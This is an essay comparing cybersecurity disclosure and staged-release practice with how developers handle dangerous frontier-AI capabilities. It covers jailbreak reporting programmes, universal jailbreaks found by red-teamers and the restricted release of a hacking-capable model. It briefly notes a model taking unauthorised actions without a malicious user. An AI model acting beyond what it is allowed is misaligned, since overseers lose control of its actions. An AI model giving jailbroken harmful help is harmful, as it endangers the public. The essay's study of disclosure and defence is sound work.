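# Cybersecurity practice as a precedent for handling dangerous AI capabilities

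## Cybersecurity, dangerous AI capabilities and how to test the comparison

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and their data from intruders. People in the field have long faced the problem that a description of a weakness in a program helps a thief as much as it helps the engineer who will repair it. Over several decades, software companies, independent researchers and governments have developed customs for dealing with this. Researchers report flaws privately before publishing them. Companies give some defenders early access to new tools and vet the people who get the dangerous ones. Governments decide which flaws to keep secret and which technology exports to block, and organisations report break-ins.

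AI developers now have a similar problem with frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Some of these models' abilities would cause severe harm in the wrong hands, and some of those same abilities also protect people. Developers and governments have turned to established cybersecurity practices, which had a track record. But those practices depend on certain features of software that security practitioners rarely spell out, because they can usually take them for granted in their own field.

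### One flaw, from discovery to repair

In a hypothetical example, nine hundred medical clinics each run their own copy of a program for booking appointments. A patient who logs in finds her record at a web address that ends in a number, such as 20417. The software checks that she has logged in, but the programmers forgot to make it check that the record is hers. If she changes the last digit, she can read another patient's record.

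The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner forbids. It causes harm only when someone uses an *exploit*, a working method or program that takes advantage of it. Here the exploit would be perhaps ten lines of code that log in as an ordinary patient, count upward from 1 and save every record they find.

Most exploits are much harder to write than this one. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, according to *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, a spring 2026 analysis from Just Security. The analysis was prompted by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its developer, Anthropic, judged too good at hacking for public release. Building exploits used to take experts a lot of time, and the analysts were alarmed that a model might do it by itself within minutes or hours of finding the flaw.

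In the clinic example, nobody at the software company knows about the missing check yet, so it is a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to repair it. Anyone with the ten lines of code can empty the records of all nine hundred clinics. Then a patient notices the problem and tells the company. Before lunch, an engineer finishes a *patch*, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. The patch compares the owner of the record with the person asking for it.

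The clinics are still exposed, because a patch protects only the copies it is installed on. Releasing it also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see which check was missing. The risk may therefore be highest in the weeks after the patch is released. Some clinics install it that night, but at another the office manager is on holiday, and a few run a version too old for the patch. Just Security put the usual lag between a patch's release and its installation at weeks to months, and noted that some schools, hospitals and utilities depend on old systems for which no patch is available.

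### What developers count as dangerous

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause severe harm, whether a person misuses the model or the model acts on its own. Most large developers publish a safety framework, which lists the capabilities they watch for and the precautions they intend to take when a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks. The three threats they covered most often were cyberattack, the automation of AI research, and help with biological weapons.

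Developers agree least about automated AI research. In METR's comparison of twelve companies, ten listed cyberattack in some form, but only six listed automated AI research as a threat in its own right. Meta treated it as something that might strengthen a model's other capabilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks exactly these three areas, with chemical weapons added to biological ones, and calls the last "AI self-improvement": the use of AI systems to develop more capable AI systems, with any degree of human direction. OpenAI sets two levels for each. At the High level a model significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before release. At the Critical level the model opens a new kind of route, and the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to release anything. In shortened form, the definitions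 that METR reproduces are these:

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful vulnerabilities | Builds working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
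| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

At least one developer has already reached the right-hand column. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as the company's first at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

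Other developers categorize dangerous capabilities differently. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, which seems odd at first because Anthropic held back Mythos.

Anthropic says it watches AI research because faster research could by itself make all the other threats develop very quickly, a reason that doesn't apply to the other items. The company counts the research threshold as met if its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also counts the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that one year brings what would otherwise have taken two, plausibly because of automation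 and with further acceleration likely. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* groups cyberattack, manipulation and weapons of mass destruction under misuse. It puts AI research in a separate section with misalignment, the problem of models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. This placement seems right, because AI research that outpaces anyone's ability to check it may involve no adversary, whereas a person who wants to make a biological weapon is a recognisable one.

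### Two ways of borrowing

People who call cybersecurity a precedent for AI can mean two different things, and a good argument for one is often mistaken for an argument for the other.

People who cite cybersecurity as a precedent may mean that developers should apply security practice to models that are good at hacking. This is hardly an analogy, because the model finds vulnerabilities in software and somebody patches them, as in existing security practice, but with more flaws to fix and less time to fix them. Analysts writing in Just Security called limited release "uniquely effective" against cyber risks because a model that finds flaws is almost as useful for patching them at scale as for attacking. They warned that other risks may need other responses.

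Or they may mean that developers should apply those practices to capabilities that have nothing to do with software. Suppose a model can guide a small team through making a pathogen, and its developer gives hospitals and vaccine makers access three months before anyone else. They would learn something, but they could not make people immune in that time the way a software company can patch a bug. Most people would be about as vulnerable on the day of general release as they were before. In this case the precedent is an analogy, and anyone who relies on it needs to argue that it holds.

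Safeguards make the distinction between vulnerabilities and capabilities somewhat less clear. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Even when that help concerns biology, a jailbreak is much like a vulnerability, because someone can report it and the developer can try to fix it. But the knowledge of biology stays in the model whether or not the fix works.

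### When publishing helps the defender

The most useful tool for judging the analogy comes from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which examines when publishing research helps those who would misuse it more than those who would prevent the misuse. They argue that the balance varies by field and list the factors it depends on.

They name two factors that matter for attackers. The first is "counterfactual possession", or whether the attacker would have discovered the knowledge himself or got it from someone else anyway. If so, secrecy keeps little from him. The second is his capacity to absorb the knowledge and apply it. A teenager could use a write-up of the clinic flaw, but a virology paper is no use to someone without a laboratory or training.

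Both factors also matter for defenders, who gain nothing from a publication that tells them what they already knew or could never use. Because defenders must also act on what they learn, Shevlane and Dafoe add three factors for them: how many resources go into looking for a solution, whether an effective solution is available, and how much it costs to get it to everyone who needs it.

Software largely meets the conditions on this list. Attackers often find flaws independently, so keeping a flaw secret gives users limited protection. Publishing it pushes the software's maker to act. A fix usually exists, and sending it to nine hundred clinics costs about as much as sending it to one.

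Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with pathogens, locks and nuclear research, where protection is difficult for different reasons. A vaccine may take years to develop and may never work, and one that does work must then be given to an enormous number of people. A lock with a known weakness can be replaced with a better one, but somebody must pay for the new locks and install them door by door. Understanding how a nuclear bomb works does almost nothing to protect a city from one.

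Shevlane and Dafoe worry that misuse of AI will often exploit *social* vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in how people and institutions behave. For example, a program that writes convincing letters in other people's names works because readers treat fluent, personal prose as a sign that a particular person wrote it, and no company can fix that with an update. Yet AI researchers had already borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security in the debate about GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019. The term implies that publishing after a delay is responsible because a fix will be ready by then. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but they deny that anyone can assume the same for AI research, and they want AI researchers to learn from a wider range of neighbouring fields.

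The warning still holds for biology and self-improvement, but less so for models that hack. Those models act on software directly, so the software comparison fits them better in 2026 than a reader of the paper in 2020 would have had much reason to expect.

The framework also has limits when applied to AI models. It covers intentional misuse and leaves unintended harm to an appendix. And it concerns published knowledge, which can't be withdrawn once people have read it, whereas a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off a user's access later. Open-weight models are closer to published articles in this respect. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter the model and no one can recall it.

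### Five questions

These factors, with two additions for what the framework leaves out, give five questions to ask of any practice that someone proposes to carry over from cybersecurity. For the clinic flaw, the answer to all five is yes, though the third answer is uncertain.

1. *Is there a definite flaw?* The clinic software lacked one check, and an engineer could point to the place where it belonged. A model's ability to help with a pathogen has no such place. It comes from the same knowledge that makes the model useful to a vaccine laboratory.

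2. *Can someone fix it?* This covers Shevlane and Dafoe's factors of resources and available solutions. It takes a remedy, and also a party with the means and the authority to apply it. The software company had both.

3. *Can the fix spread before attackers catch up?* The cost of distributing a solution counts here, and so does the chance that attackers will get the capability anyway. The time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting an equivalent one is the defenders' head start. If installing patches takes months and rival developers match a model within months, as Just Security expected of Chinese companies, the head start may run out before the work does.

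4. *Does the danger come from outsiders?* At the clinics the attackers were strangers, and the company could trust its own engineers and tools. Shevlane and Dafoe's division into attackers and defenders has the same shape. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) the company described two routes to severe cyber harm from its model. One is malicious users. The other is the model taking unauthorised actions with no malicious user present, and OpenAI noted that this can happen during internal development as well as after release. Vetting customers does nothing about that.

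5. *Does the world hold still long enough for the procedure to finish?* Reporting, repairing and installing take weeks or months. Nobody minds much, because the missing check is the same missing check in June as it was in March. A procedure for handling a model's capabilities has no such assurance if the developer has trained a more capable model before the procedure ends.

The answers are matters of degree, and a no weakens some practices more than others. Private reporting is nearly pointless unless the answers to the first two questions are yes. Restricting a model to approved users can do some good even when no fix is available, because it keeps the capability away from people who would abuse it, but it depends heavily on the fourth question. The second question probably matters most. If nobody can fix anything, a head start is only a delay, and whoever asks for it should be able to say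 how they will use the time.

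## Reporting flaws privately before publishing them

The patient who found the missing check in the clinics' booking software told only the company that makes it. This is the first step in *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishes it after an agreed time. Few people in security now object to the private report. The disagreement is about publication, because many companies don't want flaws published at all and some researchers don't want to wait.

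### From discovery to publication

If the company had ignored her, she could have gone to a coordinator, an organisation that passes finders' reports to software makers and follows up on them. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this since 1988.

A finder's report needs to explain what the flaw is, what it exposes and how to reproduce it. The steps to reproduce it matter most, because an engineer who can't reproduce a flaw can't tell whether a change has fixed it. Companies that take reports directly want much the same information. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws in the company's ordinary computer systems, also asks finders to mention any plans to publish.

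CERT/CC's staff then triage the report, which means they try to confirm it and decide whether to take the case. They turn away some genuine flaws because the harm is slight or they don't have time. If they take the case, they contact the vendor (whoever makes the software) and, if needed, help it develop and test a patch. They also warn "downstream" vendors, which build the flawed code into their own products, and try to get them the patch before anyone publishes the flaw.

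Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes the details of a flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. Staff may shorten the wait if attackers are already using the flaw, or lengthen it if the repair requires changing a technical standard that many products share. If a vendor never replies, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then publishes anyway.

A week or two before publication, the vendor and the finder see a draft of the public notice. CERT/CC or the vendor also gives the flaw a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that people discussing it know they mean the same one. After publication the flaw gets an entry in the National Vulnerability Database, where NIST, a US standards agency, has traditionally added a severity score and other details. NIST can no longer keep up with submissions, which grew by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025,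 according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io. In April 2026 NIST stopped routinely scoring flaws outside its priority groups and left about 29,000 older entries unscheduled.

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 sets out how vendors should receive reports from outsiders and publish a notice once there is a remedy. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the investigation and repair in between.

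### Why finders set deadlines

In the 1990s, researchers who felt that vendors were ignoring them posted full details of flaws on public mailing lists. Supporters of this "full disclosure" thought that attackers probably knew about the flaws already and that only embarrassment made companies act. Vendors replied that each post showed many more people how to exploit a flaw. CERT/CC's deadline is a compromise. In its policy, CERT/CC argues that finders who have no responsible way to publish often feel they have to go public to force a repair.

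Google's Project Zero team searches widely used software for zero-days. Its researchers had spent more than a decade reporting flaws and letting the vendor choose the publication date, an arrangement they call "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", though the term usually has a broader meaning. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, so the team adopted a 90-day deadline (Google Project Zero, 2019).

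Google Project Zero now follows a *90+30 policy*. A vendor has 90 days to release a patch, and if it does, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch so that users have time to install it. For example, a flaw patched on day 47 becomes public on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes then, although it may allow 14 more days if the vendor commits to releasing a patch in that time. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90.

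Vendors usually meet Project Zero's deadline. Between February 2015, when the team introduced the 14-day extension, and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. The team published the other 60 without a patch. About one fix in eight came during the extension, which suggests that vendors were timing their work to the deadline. But Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have moved its reports ahead of reports without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for other flaws, perhaps equally serious ones.

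*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides better evidence because it covers vendors in general. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a company that also published vulnerabilities, to study how long vendors took to release patches. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects were faster than closed-source vendors. Flaws did not become public at random, so some of the difference between public and undisclosed flaws may have other causes. For example, a flaw that attracts attention might both leak early and get fixed quickly.

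A later analysis by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, covering 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited, seems to contradict this. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that when somebody published exploit code before a patch existed, criminals got a head start and companies showed no extra urgency. Both findings can be right, because a description of a flaw is enough to embarrass a vendor, and adding working code greatly helps attackers without embarrassing the vendor much more.

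Project Zero argues that disclosing even unpatched flaws barely helps attackers. It usually publishes only one part of the chain of exploits an attack would need, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another way in. That argument is weaker if models like Mythos can build the rest without an expert.

In its latest change, the team began in July 2025 to announce each report of a flaw within about a week of sending it. It names the vendor, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details. Willis (2025), writing for the team, explained that a chip maker might finish a repair long before the phone makers that use its chips pass it on, and that with an early announcement those companies know to start asking about it.

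Google Project Zero was still running this trial in early November 2026, and its *Reporting Transparency* page showed that repair times varied widely. The makers of FreeType, a library for displaying fonts, fixed one flaw on the day they heard about it. Imagination, which designs graphics processors, took 101 days to fix another. Six reports had passed their deadlines without a fix, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products. The page also lists the date on which the first known user's device was protected, but most entries read "Unknown".

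### Payment and legal protection

Many companies run a *bug bounty*, a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws within a stated scope. A good programme makes clear which systems researchers may test, what they may do to them and how much the company will pay for each kind of flaw. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), millions of people worldwide have taken part in this sort of reporting, and thousands of organisations run programmes.

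Bounties can also hinder disclosure. More of them now require a non-disclosure agreement, which binds the researcher to keep the finding secret, sometimes forever. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty, has asked why anyone would sign one to tell an organisation about its own flaws, especially when it may not pay.

Confirming a flaw may also be a crime. To be sure that the clinic software had one, the patient had to open a record that wasn't hers. US federal prosecutors have had instructions since May 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the main hacking statute, but the policy doesn't bind courts, state prosecutors or companies that sue. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 has no defence for researchers. Campaigners there point out that Australia, France, Germany and several other countries have introduced protections.

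Companies can give researchers some legal protection by offering a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against those who follow the rules. Governments have also started to regulate vendors. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to have a disclosure process and, from 11 September 2026, to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products.

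### Where a model differs from a program

The usual procedure works for ordinary flaws in AI products, but jailbreaks are harder to handle this way. If a chatbot's website shows one customer another customer's conversations, for example, an engineer can find the faulty code and correct it.

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can at least change it for every user at once, without waiting for customers to install an update. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies that learn of a jailbreak can usually do something about it. Both find jailbreaks professionally. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a research non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments.

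The developer's options are less definite than a software patch. It can train the model further to refuse, or adjust its classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and block them. Either makes harmful help less likely. But the weakness was not caused by a missing line of code, and nobody can inspect the model afterwards to confirm that it is gone. The same request may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, so even a claim that the model has the flaw needs to include how often the request succeeds.

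*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues that machine learning needs its own disclosure process for reasons like these. In a trial of the idea at the DEF CON hacker conference, the organisers gave participants documents describing what a model was meant to do, asked for statistically valid evidence that it did otherwise, and had an independent panel settle disputes. Such evidence seems a sensible substitute for pointing at a line of code, though it requires much more work from the person reporting the flaw.

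Fixing one jailbreak can leave many others. A *universal* jailbreak is one that works across a wide range of harmful questions. FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of them in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public. The UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that succeeded on every malicious hacking request the institute tried. A developer that blocks only the exact method in each report could be fixing jailbreaks for a very long time.

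Google gives roughly this reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, saying that fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If one report is enough to block a class, reporting reduces the danger much as it does in software. If the developer can block only the jailbreak that was reported, a reporting programme is mainly useful for showing people how weak the safeguards are.

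A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. When many software products share a flawed component, a problem CERT/CC has long experience with, the component's maker can write one patch for all of them. AI developers whose models share a weakness may have no code in common, so each has to devise its own fix, and whoever publishes first exposes the others. All of them need to hear about the weakness at about the same time, and the finder must be free to tell them. *Policy Pulse* warned in May 2026 that existing reporting forms, severity scores and timetables were not built for a single finding that affects hundreds of millions of people.

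Judging how serious a jailbreak is turns out to be awkward as well, because it depends on what the model can do and on what attackers can already do without it. In summer 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Assessors score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
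- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, the assessment stops at level 0.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to illustrate how a jailbreak's severity rating can fall over time. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been rated serious, but one that gets today's models to find it scores zero because every security scanner already detects it. A jailbreak's rating can presumably also rise, if it unlocked little on one model but also works on a more capable successor. A method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores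 zero for ease of discovery, so publishing it would itself make it more severe.

Assessors may raise the final level when a jailbreak has no near-term fix. Flaws like this have been rare in conventional security. By July 2025, Project Zero had extended its disclosure deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors. In AI models, deep flaws that take months to fix might well be normal.

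The repair step fails for open-weight models because the developer can publish an improved version but can't change the copies people have already downloaded. The clinics were slow to install their patch, but they wanted it because their patients' records were at stake. Someone who keeps an open-weight model to misuse it would have to install the fix himself, and won't. He may not even need a jailbreak, since he can retrain his copy until it stops refusing. A private report can still help the developer with its next model, and companies that run the current one for customers can add their own classifiers.

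Finally, the evidence of a flaw can itself be dangerous. To prove that a jailbreak reveals how to make a chemical weapon, a researcher has to obtain the instructions and show them to somebody. Possessing sexual images of children, real or generated, may be a crime even when they are the proof. Longpre and colleagues examined twelve reporting systems and found that only one gave guidance on that.

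### Who accepts reports of jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, as of August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. The terms below come from their account, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and OpenAI's (2026) announcement of its current biology programme.

| Programme | Who may report | Payment | What the finder may reveal |
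|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: hacking jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | None | The findings, once the finder has agreed the timing with Anthropic; the finder may also tell other affected developers |
| Anthropic: universal jailbreaks for biological threats | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Nothing about any jailbreak, even a fixed one, without Anthropic's consent |
| OpenAI: universal jailbreaks for biological threats, GPT-5.6 onward | Accepted applicants | $50,000, or less for partial success | Applicants must sign an NDA |

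The NDA for the previous round, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI runs separate bounties for other safety problems and ordinary security flaws.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which offer no way to describe a method and no promise of a reply. SpaceXAI gives an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Companies may stay silent for legal reasons, because acknowledging a report creates a record that might later help someone sue them for negligence.

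Anthropic treats hacking very differently from biology. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to outside pressure, because the open programme appeared after an alleged hacking jailbreak had led the US government to shut off access to Fable 5. They may be right about the motive, but the fields do differ, since publication helps defenders far less in biology than in software. That difference justifies keeping the biological instructions secret, and probably the prompts that produced them. It doesn't obviously justify forbidding researchers to mention that a jailbreak existed after the company has fixed it, or to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

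Keeping jailbreaks secret protects less than it might seem to, because attackers look for them too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Some researchers who would have reported privately refuse to sign the NDAs, and others post what they find on social media.

### Proposals for a shared system

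Security researchers, lawyers and AI researchers met in 2024 to discuss testing by people outside AI companies. The resulting paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and others, made three proposals. Researchers should use a standard report format and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers should run disclosure programmes that cover safety problems as well as security ones, and give researchers a safe harbour. Someone should also build a system for sending reports to everyone affected. The safe harbour is especially important for AI because asking a model for harmful material usually breaks its terms of use, even when the person asking is testing whether it will refuse.

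In July 2026, several of the same people released FLARE-AI, an attempt to build that system. Longpre and colleagues first compared twelve existing ways to report AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the twelve accepted anonymous reports. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Most recorded a model's name but not its exact version, or whether the person had used it through a website or another company's product. Engineers need these details to reproduce a fault. Some researchers had found flaws in several companies' models and did not know where to report them.

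One proposal is a single online form for reporting flaws. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops the submission and directs the person to the proper authorities. The answers to the first two questions determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in about thirty.

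The software then produces a report in a standard machine-readable format, suggests recipients, and sends it to the developers, agencies and databases that the reporter picks. By default it keeps no copy, so attackers have no central store of unfixed flaws to steal. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that specialists at CERT/CC, one possible recipient, can check whether other vendors have the same weakness, arrange disclosure with all of them and issue a CVE number.

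FLARE-AI makes it easier to report a flaw, but developers don't have to act on the reports. Its designers tested prototypes with researchers who had real flaws to report, but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave concentrate on what happens after a report arrives. They ask developers to do four things immediately. NDAs should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and let them inform governments and other affected developers at any time. Developers should publish their standards for grading severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert, because a company that advertises its safeguards has a reason to understate how serious a jailbreak is. Developers should accept reports all year and on many kinds of harm. They should also routinely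 exchange data on jailbreaks and fixes, which members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already have an agreement to do.

In the longer run they want an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would vet the people who submit reports, grade every jailbreak by one standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once. Everyone would then keep quiet for a limited period while the developers worked on fixes. Afterwards the finder could publish with credit and collect a bounty the developers jointly funded.

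This plan is weakest at the end of the quiet period. Project Zero's deadline works because vendors know that the technical details will come out on day 90 whether or not they are ready. Nobody responsible could threaten to publish a working jailbreak for biological weapons, and a developer that expects only a general summary has less reason to hurry. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have the clearinghouse publish the number and severity of jailbreaks for each model and how long each developer took to fix them, much as Project Zero does for software vendors. They also think the clearinghouse could give regulators a basis for setting compulsory repair times, which may be the only effective deadlines when publishing the flaw is too dangerous.

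## Staged release and the head start it gives defenders

In the clinic example, the patient reported the flaw privately, which gave the software company some time to repair it before strangers were likely to find out. *Staged release* is meant to provide similar time when the danger comes from a whole tool rather than a single flaw. The developer gives the tool to a small group, then to larger groups, and perhaps eventually to everyone.

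### From test versions to GPT-2

Software companies normally stage their releases just to catch faults before they reach most users. A company with ten million users might send an update to its own staff, then to one user in a hundred, and watch for crashes before sending it to everybody else. If something breaks, engineers withdraw the update and most people never notice. It hardly matters who the first users are, since they are only there to find faults.

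In February 2019 OpenAI used staged release for a different purpose. GPT-2 could continue a paragraph in fluent prose, and the company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It first published a version less than a tenth the size of the largest one. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two graduate students had trained and published a copy of similar size, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

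It's hard to say what the nine months of GPT-2's staged release achieved. Some researchers used the time to work on detecting machine-written text, but readers had no equivalent of a software patch to install. OpenAI also released the model's weights at every stage, so it could not have withdrawn a version that turned out to be harmful.

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is much closer to security practice. The company kept the model on its own servers, and the first people to get access had specific flaws to fix.

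### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Over a few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic, the model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it, and had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The maintainers of all three programs had patched these flaws by the time of the announcement.

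The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some tasks required a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, and no model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. AISI had also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

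A later version of Mythos Preview got through that network in 6 of 10 attempts, and through a second network, which the earlier version had failed to get through, in 3 of 10. But these networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, but could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

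In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured skill at writing exploits by combining about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Mythos Preview scored roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded flaws of high or critical severity was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But companies had also suddenly started spending far more on searching, and Epoch AI could not rule out that older models would have found the same flaws for the same money. AISLE, a startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased.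 Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a much-audited program for transferring data, but only one was real, and it was minor. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

If that is right, attackers already had much of the ability to find flaws before April, and Anthropic's restriction mostly denied them the ability to turn a flaw into a working attack.

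### Who got the model, and when

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They were to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems and in the open-source code they depend on. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software. That split looks odd in hindsight because finding vulnerabilities turned out to be easier than fixing them, though partners could also spend the credits on writing patches.

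On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either.

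One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, and said its safeguards were now robust enough for general release. The last tests may have finished that week, but Anthropic had set the condition for release itself and also judged whether it had met it.

The safeguards are classifiers that watch for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which at launch happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the hacking safeguards lifted. Both models have been available since, apart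 from an interruption in June ordered by the US government, and Anthropic has replaced them with newer versions. It offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to defenders and life scientists it has vetted.

The public got a model of this class nine weeks after the first partners did. The timing depended on the classifiers, and apparently not on how far repairs had progressed. Since June, the defenders' head start over other users has depended on the classifiers continuing to work.

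### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

Glasswing's results come in two parts, and outsiders can check only one. One part comes from the partners searching their own software. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in version 148. Nobody has published how many flaws the partners have repaired in total.

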